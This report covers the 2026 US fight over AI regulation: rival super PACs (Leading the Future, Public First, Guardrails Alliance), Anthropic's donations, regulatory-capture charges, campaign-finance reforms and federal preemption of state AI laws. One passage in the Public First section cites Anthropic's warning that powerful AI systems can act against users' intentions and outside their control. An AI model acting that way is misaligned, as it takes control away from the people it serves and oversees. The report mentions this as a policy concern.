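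The conservative site Townhall overstated Altman's remarks in its headline, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). Altman was talking mainly about public opinion, and he spoke a month before the general election. A super PAC can fail to make AI popular and still help elect lawmakers who vote the way its donors want, and Fairshake never tried to make voters like crypto. Altman's remarks are better evidence that OpenAI's policy had moved away from the network's. By October, OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly joining Anthropic's in support of new safety requirements.

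### The objection that a framework can be empty

"National framework" can mean a detailed federal law or only a ban on state regulation. Critics suspect that Leading the Future would be satisfied with just the ban, which Ted Lieu calls "preempting with nothing". Companies would then be free of state rules on safety, consumer protection and liability, with no federal rules to replace them.

The network replies that it wants national rules in place of state ones. It promised to support candidates who favor a national framework for regulating AI, which is at least nominally a demand for regulation. Supporters can add that the details are for Congress to decide. A law without real standards would also have trouble passing the Senate, because it would need votes from Democrats, who could insist on such standards in return for overriding state laws.

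That is a reasonable answer, but the network's stated aims do little to support it. Its launch statement listed the kinds of policy it would oppose, and the aims quoted from it did not include safety tests, a duty to report incidents or a rule on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Altman, by contrast, told Politico roughly where he would draw the line, in enough detail for people to debate it or draft a bill from it. He would require testing of the most advanced models and would not license models a generation or two behind them, even if some harm resulted.

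The network's only target was a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and it never spent against a candidate for wanting federal rules that were too weak. Lawmakers who watched the 2026 campaign would have learned that supporting strict rules could lead the network to spend against them, but very little about which rules it could accept.

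## Public First and the case for stronger safeguards

Former US Representatives Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First in late 2025 so that lawmakers who support AI rules would also have financial backing. Carson later described its purpose in a statement quoted by Axios: "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

### The case for a counterweight

Supporters of stronger rules start with what the models can do. Announcing its first gift to the network, Anthropic (2026) warned that people already misuse AI for cyberattacks and might one day misuse it for weapons, and that powerful systems can act against their users' intentions and outside their control. By July the company could cite its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according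 to Anthropic (2026). The company gave the model only to selected defenders so that they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them.

That was one company's choice, and another developer with an equally capable model might have sold it to anyone, as the country had what Anthropic described in February as no official guardrails and no prospect of a federal framework. Carson told CNBC that AI has great benefits and great dangers, and that companies can't "just release them into the wild with no government concern."

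The network also argues that most voters agree with it. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. On its *Who we are* page, Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group on the same side, cites another poll in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little. Advocates picked these polls, and people who want more regulation may not support a particular bill. But majorities in both parties would help the network, which needs votes from both.

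Soon after the launch, the blogger Daniel Eth explained in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* why the cause needs a super PAC even if voters already want rules. Few people choose a candidate because of AI policy, so a politician who defies voters on it risks little, while one who defies a rich donor risks millions of dollars in attack ads on other subjects. When large donors are on both sides, Eth argued, their threats roughly offset each other and the politician has more reason to side with voters.

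Eth thought Public First could manage this with less money than its opponent. The first advertisements in a primary make an unknown candidate familiar, and later ones have less effect. Politicians had always known that the AI industry could spend heavily, so they would be more surprised to see large sums on the other side. A fight between two super PACs would also make news, which might lead more people to vote on the issue.

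Some donors gave for much the same reason. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, said he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising because he didn't want AI companies to repeat what the crypto industry had done in 2024. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who donated $500,000, gave a similar reason in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

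The argument for a counterweight is strongest when one side has far more money, which was less true by November. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists $44.4 million in election spending by committees that wanted stronger rules or opposed the industry, and $27.9 million by the industry's side. The industry figure looks too low, because Molly White's tracker counts $37.3 million for Leading the Future's network alone. With that correction, the industry's opponents probably still spent slightly more, although Leading the Future kept a larger reserve.

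Public First also represents only some of the public's concerns. Eth expected it to stay out of fights over data centers, even though a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose building them nearby.

### Founders and structure

Carson, a Democrat, represented Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005, held senior Pentagon posts under President Barack Obama, and ran the University of Tulsa until May 2025. He is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI rules. Stewart is a Republican from Utah. He helped launch an AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, and said its approach took inspiration from the administration's AI Action Plan. His role makes it harder to dismiss the network as a Democratic project.

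The nonprofit, Public First Action, raises money and campaigns on AI policy. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democratic candidates, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the one for Republicans. A third super PAC, Public First, can support either party. The arrangement resembles Leading the Future's, except that the parent is a nonprofit.

Most of the money stayed in the nonprofit in the first months. In April, Carson told Axios that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash. Defending Our Values had finished the first quarter with about $1.3 million.

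According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of White's tracker, the super PACs spent $23.3 million on 14 races during the primaries, two-thirds of it supporting Democrats. More than half of the total, $13.2 million, went to Alex Bores in Manhattan. In the other races, they put far more effort into finding Republican allies, spending about $2.4 million on Democrats and $7.3 million on contests involving Republicans. The Republican figure includes $838,000 spent against Republican candidates. They spent nothing against Democrats.

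### What it asks of candidates

Public First Action sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that it asks for their positions on transparency, protecting children and the effects of AI on jobs. The questionnaire also covers national security, whistleblower protections, and how the federal government and the states should share responsibility for AI. Carson and Stewart wanted candidates to treat AI as a normal campaign topic.

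According to Anthropic's February post, the group would work to require developers of the most advanced models to tell the public more about how they manage risks. It would also support a strong federal framework. Until Congress enacted stronger safeguards, the group would oppose any attempt to override state laws. It would also support export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks.

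The network looked broadly for allies in its first advertisements. Public First Action praised Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, for supporting the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The latter would write into law the national AI framework Trump called for in an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Defending Our Values supported Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. A candidate could therefore win the network's support without opposing a national framework, and Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state ones.

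The term "safeguards" can be as vague as "national framework". Both networks say they want to protect children online, and CNBC concluded that the differences between them are more nuanced than "pro" and "anti" regulation. A candidate can promise transparency on a questionnaire and later vote for a law that requires little of it.

Anthropic made more specific demands when it announced its July gift. It wants the law to require developers to test models that could cause a catastrophe, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It also wants governments to be able to check developers' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm. The company wrote that models had advanced so fast that transparency was no longer enough. Support from Public First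 does not commit a candidate to all of Anthropic's proposals.

### Anthropic's gifts and their terms

Anthropic announced its first $20 million on February 12, 2026. The company said that vast resources had gone to organizations opposing safeguards, that few organized efforts existed on the other side, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while Congress and the states made policy. Anthropic's terms rule out using the gift as money for candidates, although the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it that way.

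Transformer reported in the spring that Public First Action could not use Anthropic's gift to "influence federal elections". That wording would have allowed spending on races for governor and state legislature. In July, Anthropic said the ban applied to both of its gifts and covered federal, state and local elections.

Anthropic's $20 million gift, announced on July 21, was its second and brought its total to $40 million. Three weeks earlier, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February, so at most a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action had announced by then came from the company. White's tracker describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. It is the largest publicly known donor, but most of the announced money came from other donors.

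The restriction probably matters less than it seems. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, the nonprofit can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. Under tax rules, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit may not make elections its main activity, so a bigger education budget also leaves room for more election spending. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among donors making "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies." Under the terms of the gifts, that description doesn't fit Anthropic's own dollars, but the gifts very likely made it easier for the network to spend on elections.

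Education can also look much like campaigning. Public First Action launched its advertisement about Blackburn on the day Anthropic announced its first gift. Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, described the planned campaign as "thanking" Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on technology. Such an advertisement can help a candidate without asking anyone to vote for her. Urwin also wrote that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had reportedly said in September 2025 that the company was "actively working" on a larger super PAC strategy to bring more supporters of regulation to Washington.

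Six Anthropic employees gave directly to the super PACs. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million, which White's tracker dates to May 4. Researcher Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, and Jan Leike, who leads work on making models behave as intended, gave $400,000. The tracker lists the six employees' gifts, which total $3,154,900, under the company's name, but they were personal gifts, which Anthropic's ban on election spending does not cover.

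If Greg Brockman's much larger personal donation to Leading the Future reflects on OpenAI, then by the same reasoning Amodei's donation reflects on Anthropic.

### Guardrails Alliance

Public First's mix of Republican allies and AI company money did not appeal to everyone who wanted stronger rules. Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance on June 18, 2026, with about $5 million from tech workers, labor unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reported that they hoped to raise $15 million. Curi reports that the group had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Gage lists the group's backers as AI industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

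Thomas said the aim was to provide a "political home" for people who feared that AI companies were trying to buy elections, not to match Leading the Future "dollar for dollar." The group set out to support candidates who favor safety rules, build a coalition of workers and parents, and expose where the industry's money comes from. It spent $250,000 supporting Bores in its first race.

Guardrails Alliance's tracker of Leading the Future's money cites FEC filings for a total of $125.5 million. That is far more than the filings show and close to the amount the network announced. Guardrails Alliance also has its own nonprofit.

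The group is openly more partisan than Public First. Blavity quotes Thomas as saying that people can still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector." She also told Curi that Democrats should step "boldly" into the space that Republican leaders had left by siding against most Americans on AI. Carson and Stewart try to persuade politicians of both parties that they can support safeguards without hurting themselves politically, while Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix try to make taking the industry's money a political liability.

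In October the group announced $1.2 million in advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). They were Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Some Democrats objected that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. That concern is reasonable in close districts, but Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist, so his defeat would not have given the seat to a Republican.

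Leading the Future told Curi that anyone serious about safety should build a coalition broad enough to get a law through the Senate. Public First could make the same argument to Guardrails Alliance, its smaller ally. Guardrails Alliance's strategy could also hurt Public First, since voters who learn to distrust AI money may not distinguish between Brockman's and Amodei's.

### The charge of regulatory capture

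According to White's tracker, critics suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or one company in it, gets the government to make rules that serve its own interests. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes much of what it finds, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival that still has to build a safety team. A company known for caution may also gain customers when people worry about AI.

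The charge fits some of Anthropic's requests better than others. The company wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Anthropic defends these measures on national security grounds, which may be a good reason, but they would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with it, often at lower prices.

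Anthropic's proposals for American developers are harder to explain as an attack on small rivals. The company wants transparency rules to cover only developers of the most powerful models. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that it supported California's SB 53, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Startups below that threshold are exempt from this requirement, while Google and OpenAI can easily afford to comply. A rule based on a model's power would be riskier for newcomers, because a small company that built a very capable model could face the same tests as Google.

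Public First's defenders can also point to donors from competing companies. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had contributed, and White's tracker shows $250,000 from people at Google DeepMind. These donors have no obvious reason to help Anthropic win customers, so their gifts are good evidence that the cause has support beyond one company. They do not reveal Anthropic's own motives, however, and the recorded gifts from its competitors' employees are much smaller than those from Anthropic's own employees.

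Better evidence comes from positions that could lose Anthropic money or political favor. The power to block dangerous models and the fines would both apply to its own future releases. The company also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. By the fall of 2026, Curi reports, Trump's allies had begun new attacks on Anthropic and on safety advocates from effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A company seeking only commercial advantage would have had good reason to avoid this conflict.

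Even this evidence has limits. A proposed rule does a company little harm until it becomes law, and a rule that delays every advanced model would not necessarily make Anthropic fall behind. The company's leaders may sincerely fear the technology and also expect to do well under the rules they propose. The text of a bill would be more informative than their motives, especially whether it would let regulators stop one of Anthropic's own models and whether a new competitor could afford to comply.

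## The case against corporate election money on either side

Some critics object to both networks, regardless of the rules each supports. They argue that a few companies and very rich people should not be able to help choose the lawmakers who will regulate them. Campaign Legal Center and Public Citizen have made this case most fully, and several candidates campaigned on it in 2026.

### How election money becomes policy

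In its September 2026 case study, Campaign Legal Center argues that outside money matters at every stage of an election. A super PAC's support, or the lack of it, can decide who is able to mount a serious campaign. The super PAC's ads can tip a close race, and the winner may be reluctant to support a bill that its corporate donors oppose. Those companies also send lobbyists once the winner takes office.

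Campaign Legal Center traces the AI industry's spending to late 2024, when the industry and other interests gave millions of dollars to the incoming president. The group says the donors turned to Congress after those gifts had brought them influence over the administration's policy.

The study concludes that a small group's preferences drown out everyone else's. It names Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, and makes no exception for donors who want strict rules.

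Campaign Legal Center compares AI companies with oil and drug companies, which have combined election spending with lobbying for decades. Transparency International U.S.'s *How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode US Climate Policy* (2025) lists recent federal decisions that favored the oil industry, such as reopening land and offshore areas to drilling and rolling back or limiting methane rules. It argues that the timing and direction of these decisions raise concerns about private influence. But Trump had campaigned on more drilling, so his administration might have made many of them without that influence.

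In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of large AI events for signs of companies shaping policy. They identified 27 patterns, and the techniques resembled those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is better evidence of what companies tried than of whether they succeeded.

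### "Corporate supremacist" super PACs

Claypool, of Public Citizen, calls Leading the Future, Fairshake and Win for America "corporate supremacist" super PACs because they put the interests of their business backers above either party or any candidate. He quotes Leading the Future's stated aim of "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates".

An industry's political influence is hard to vote against when the industry has allies in both parties. People who dislike a party's program can vote for the other party, but the industry keeps some of its influence whichever wins.

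Claypool leaves Public First off his list, although it also supports candidates in both parties over a single issue. Whether it belongs there depends on whether safeguards are a corporate interest. Most of the money it announced came from donors other than Anthropic. The Nation (2026) criticizes both sides and compares the AI lobby to AIPAC because the two have used vaguely named super PACs and ads that don't mention the issue their donors care about.

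The advocacy group Demand Progress tracks only Leading the Future's money. The American Prospect (2026) attributes this to the group's limited resources and to Anthropic seeming "at least somewhat less evil". This choice makes sense for someone who mainly wants AI regulation, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that no company should have this much influence over who regulates it.

### Candidates who refused AI money

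On March 26, 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, urged politicians to pledge not to take AI money. She predicted that Democrats who took it would lose trust and that the money would "end up being toxic anyway" (Latin Times, 2026). Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative running for Congress, agreed (Fox News, *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal*). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont asked Democrats to refuse help from all super PACs (Axios, *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*, 2026).

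A candidate can return a check from an AI executive but cannot stop a super PAC from buying advertisements, only disown the help. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* describes one awkward attempt to disown it. After a Leading the Future affiliate disclosed spending $275,555 to support Representative Val Hoyle, her representative said she had neither sought the endorsement nor known about it beforehand. Shortly after Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle appeared to backtrack and said she refused to ignore industry.

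The People's Pledge tries to solve this problem by having rival candidates agree to the same terms. Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown signed it during their 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts. If an outside group ran an ad that helped one of them, that candidate had to give half the ad's cost to a charity the other chose. The pledge significantly reduced outside advertising in the race, according to The American Prospect (2026). Troy Jackson, a Democrat running for governor of Maine, took the pledge in 2026 and urged his primary opponents to do the same. The pledge works only if rivals sign too, and in a crowded primary it may be hard to tell which candidate an attack ad helps.

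A more common promise is to refuse money from corporate PACs, which collect limited donations from a company's staff and pass them to candidates. The reform group End Citizens United began organizing these pledges in 2018. Some candidates who signed still take money from leadership PACs, which are run by other politicians and may accept corporate PAC money. End Citizens United told Spotlight PA (2026) that this does not break the pledge.

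Even a promise to refuse only corporate PAC money takes time to keep. In NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026), one House Democrat anonymously described having to choose between official meetings and meetings with individual donors. The article also cites an analysis by the progressive think tank Data for Progress, which found that Democrats who refuse corporate PAC money do significantly better against Republicans than those who take it.

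Other candidates made the industry's influence a campaign issue. Abdul El-Sayed, who narrowly won Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August, blamed "corrupting money" for data center projects that local people did not want, according to WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*. Also in Michigan, Democrat Will Lawrence won a House seat from Tom Barrett, who had taken donations from tech executives. In In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, two organizers whose group canvassed in the area credit Lawrence's AI platform for the win. But Democrats gained seats across the country, so one victory in a swing district is weak evidence for their claim. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded more modestly from the June primaries that challenging the industry did not seem politically toxic.

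### Proposed reforms

The DISCLOSE Act would leave spending unlimited but reveal more donors. Groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections would have to name anyone who gave them more than $10,000, even if the money passed through other organizations first. Their advertisements would also have to identify their top funders, according to *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse, 2026).

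The act would reveal little new about Leading the Future's main super PAC, whose filings already name the four people who gave nearly all its money. It would reveal more about the two networks' nonprofits, but a nonprofit could pay for its election work from a separate fund and name only that fund's donors. Gifts restricted to educating the public, like Anthropic's, could therefore stay secret if the donor wished.

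Courts have generally upheld disclosure rules, so the main obstacle to new ones is Congress. In March, 186 Democrats reintroduced the DISCLOSE Act, according to *Whitehouse, Pappas, and Colleagues Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act to End Corrupting Influence* (2026), from Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's office. The bill will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and find Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

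Some reformers think disclosure does too little. Move to Amend's *The New Political Kingmakers* argues that knowing who spent $20 million on an election does not restore the voices the spending overwhelmed.

The Abolish Super PACs Act, presented in May 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would extend to super PACs the existing $5,000 annual limit on gifts to other political committees. Under that limit, the four people who gave Leading the Future $75 million could have given it at most $40,000 combined over the two-year cycle. The bill text from Sanders's office also covers committees that fund other super PACs, so Leading the Future could not avoid the limit by leaving the advertising to its affiliates.

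Rich donors could still get around a limit on super PAC contributions by buying advertisements in their own names, as *Buckley* allows, or by giving to nonprofits, which are not political committees. But they could no longer put unlimited money into a shared super PAC with a bland name.

The bill conflicts with the *SpeechNow* ruling, which removed limits on gifts to super PACs. Its sponsors argue that the judges confused these gifts with the groups' own spending. Even if an independent advertisement cannot corrupt a candidate, a donor can promise a candidate a large gift to a super PAC in return for a favor. Bribery law already recognizes that a bribe can go to a third party.

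The Supreme Court has never reviewed *SpeechNow* (Bangor Daily News, 2025), but a case from Maine could give it the chance. Nearly 75% of the state's voters approved limits on contributions to super PACs in November 2024, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al. and Equal Citizens*. A federal judge blocked the law in July 2025, holding that *Citizens United* rules out such limits, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the law. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

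Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor behind the Maine law, thinks this appeals court is the best place for the challenge because it has no precedent on *SpeechNow*, according to News From The States. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on party spending may have hurt his chances. Charles Miller, a lawyer for the groups challenging the law, told the outlet that the decision left the lower courts with nothing to do. Lessig replied that it concerned a different question, and he is right that the justices did not rule on super PACs. But *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (Martin and Totenberg, 2026) reported that they split 6 to 3 along ideological lines. The majority also overruled an earlier decision in order to strike down the limits. The same justices seem unlikely to approve new ones, and a loss at the Supreme Court would make *SpeechNow*'s rule much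 harder to challenge.

In September 2025, Senator Adam Schiff of California and three House Democrats introduced a constitutional amendment, the Citizens Over Corporations Amendment, that would overturn *Citizens United* and related decisions. Schiff's office, in *The Citizens Over Corporations Amendment* (2025), also criticizes the distinction between contributions and spending that the court drew in *Buckley*. Addressing *Buckley* matters for AI super PACs because an amendment that restricted only corporations would not limit spending from the personal fortunes behind Leading the Future. Any amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and the approval of 38 states, so it would require broad Republican support.

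Sanders also wants public financing of elections, according to *Rep. Summer Lee, Sen. Bernie Sanders Unveil Bill to Abolish Super PACs* (2026), published by Lee's office. Candidates who received public money would depend less on donors, but super PACs could still spend against them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona program that gave publicly funded candidates more money when privately funded opponents or outside groups outspent them. A new program would probably have to offer amounts that did not rise in response to attack ads.

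### Free speech and rival money

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the First Amendment forbids limits like Maine's. Reaching voters costs money, so limiting how much people may pool for advertisements also limits how many voters the advertisements reach. Strict limits can also protect incumbents, since voters already know them and a challenger has to spend money to become known.

Reformers answer that a few donors can drown out everyone else. But in *Buckley*, the Supreme Court refused to let the government restrict some people's speech to make others' relatively louder. It accepted preventing corruption as a reason for limits, so the Abolish Super PACs Act relies on the risk of bribery. Campaign Legal Center's complaint about drowned-out voices is broader than that. It may be a good reason to amend the Constitution, but it is a weak defense for a law under current precedent.

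Public First's supporters reply, more practically, that Leading the Future needs a counterweight. This is a strong objection to voluntary pledges but not to a law that binds both sides. Politicians can benefit from the current rules and vote to change them without being inconsistent. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, co-sponsored the Abolish Super PACs Act and also received more than $1 million in support from groups skeptical of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

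Party super PACs spent much more than AI companies did, and unions pay for election advertising too. Claypool's distinction partly answers this point, because a party has to defend a whole program to voters. But a $5,000 limit would also apply to party and union super PACs, which gives leaders in both parties a reason to resist it.

Daniel Eth argues that rival AI money partly cancels out. This fits the Manhattan primary, where both networks spent millions, but fits most other races poorly. Leading the Future's network spent on 50 candidates, while Public First's super PACs entered only 14 races during the primaries. Rouhandeh counted $9 million in spending by AI-skeptic groups against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats, so industry-backed Democrats had less reason to fear attacks than industry-backed Republicans.

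Even if both sides spent equal sums, their spending would offset only on issues where the donors disagree. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White said the conflict between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". People who want fewer data centers or slower automation of jobs may find that neither side's donors are funding candidates who agree with them.

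## Should federal law override state AI laws?

The two networks disagree most clearly about preemption. Leaders of both have told reporters that they could accept a federal law that replaces state laws, but the networks differ on how much Congress must offer in return and on what should happen to state laws until it does.

### Floors, ceilings and bans

Different forms of preemption would have different effects on accident reporting. California gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. If Congress banned state AI laws without replacing them, no developer would have to report these incidents. If it made 15 days a national floor, New York could keep its shorter deadline. If it made 15 days a ceiling, New York would lose its deadline, and no state could require faster reporting even after an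 accident showed that 15 days was too long.

If the federal rules are as strict as the strictest state's, it makes little difference at first whether they are a floor or a ceiling. It matters when a state wants to respond to a problem that Congress did not foresee, because a floor would let the state add stricter rules and a ceiling would not.

Congress can override state laws on how companies develop AI models while leaving in place laws on how employers or schools use them. It can also set the override to expire after a few years.

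### What each network would accept

Josh Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". He denied that the network opposes state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins that the framework should offer protections while fostering innovation, and that this is very difficult to do state by state. Both men were describing federal AI rules combined with a limit on how far states can go beyond them.

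Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, had gone further in late 2025. In TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, he confirmed that the group supports preemption even without federal consumer protections specific to AI. He argued that existing fraud and product liability laws can deal with the harm AI does. That is close to what Ted Lieu calls "preempting with nothing" and is better evidence for the critics' suspicions than anything in the network's launch statement. Vlasto spoke later, in July 2026, so the network may have changed its position, or its leaders may disagree about how much federal regulation they want.

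Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for a deal. Brad Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order."

But Carson opposed even a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that offered federal safety rules for the largest developers in return for a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, he called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He objected that the bill would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling while the technology was still changing fast.

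Both networks could therefore support a full federal standard in principle, but their fallback positions differ widely. Public First can accept a federal minimum that leaves companies subject to stricter state laws, which would deny Leading the Future the single rulebook it wants. Leamer's position would allow a ban on state rules with no federal standard to replace them, which Public First exists partly to prevent.

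### Two defeats in 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote in May 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, writes that the version senators removed was a five-year pause, because supporters had already shortened the ban to try to save it. The vote exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

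The ban would have affected far more than the companies that build advanced models. Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

Republican leaders tried again in November to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) notes that Trump endorsed the idea on social media a day after reports of the plan. State attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that in early December the House majority leader,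 Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the proposal as overriding most state AI laws without adding any federal regulatory framework. The proposal never got a vote of its own. Both attempts failed while Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the White House.

### The executive order

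On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the money left over in a federal broadband program after states have paid to build networks.

The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to identify onerous state AI laws, but even before it named any, the risk of losing broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In other states, members of both parties kept introducing AI bills, and the national total continued to rise.

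### From a ban to a bargain in 2026

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers from states with strong AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a more detailed compromise on June 4, their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws specifically about developing AI models, but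 they could still regulate how people use them. State attorneys general would help enforce the new federal standards.

The offer divided people who wanted stronger rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

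Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override and introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their duties grow with company size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes annual audits for large developers and ongoing assessment by licensed outside evaluators for the largest. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These provisions come close to what Anthropic had asked for two days earlier.

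In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, even though these laws already exist. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Trahan's office, the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft.

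Senators were negotiating a separate bill. According to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on it with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

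On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that changed its federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two committees. The bill will expire in January if Congress does not pass it.

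In less than 18 months, the leading House proposal changed from a ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules in their place, to a set of federal rules that states could exceed. The newer proposal is much closer to Public First's position than to Leading the Future's.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

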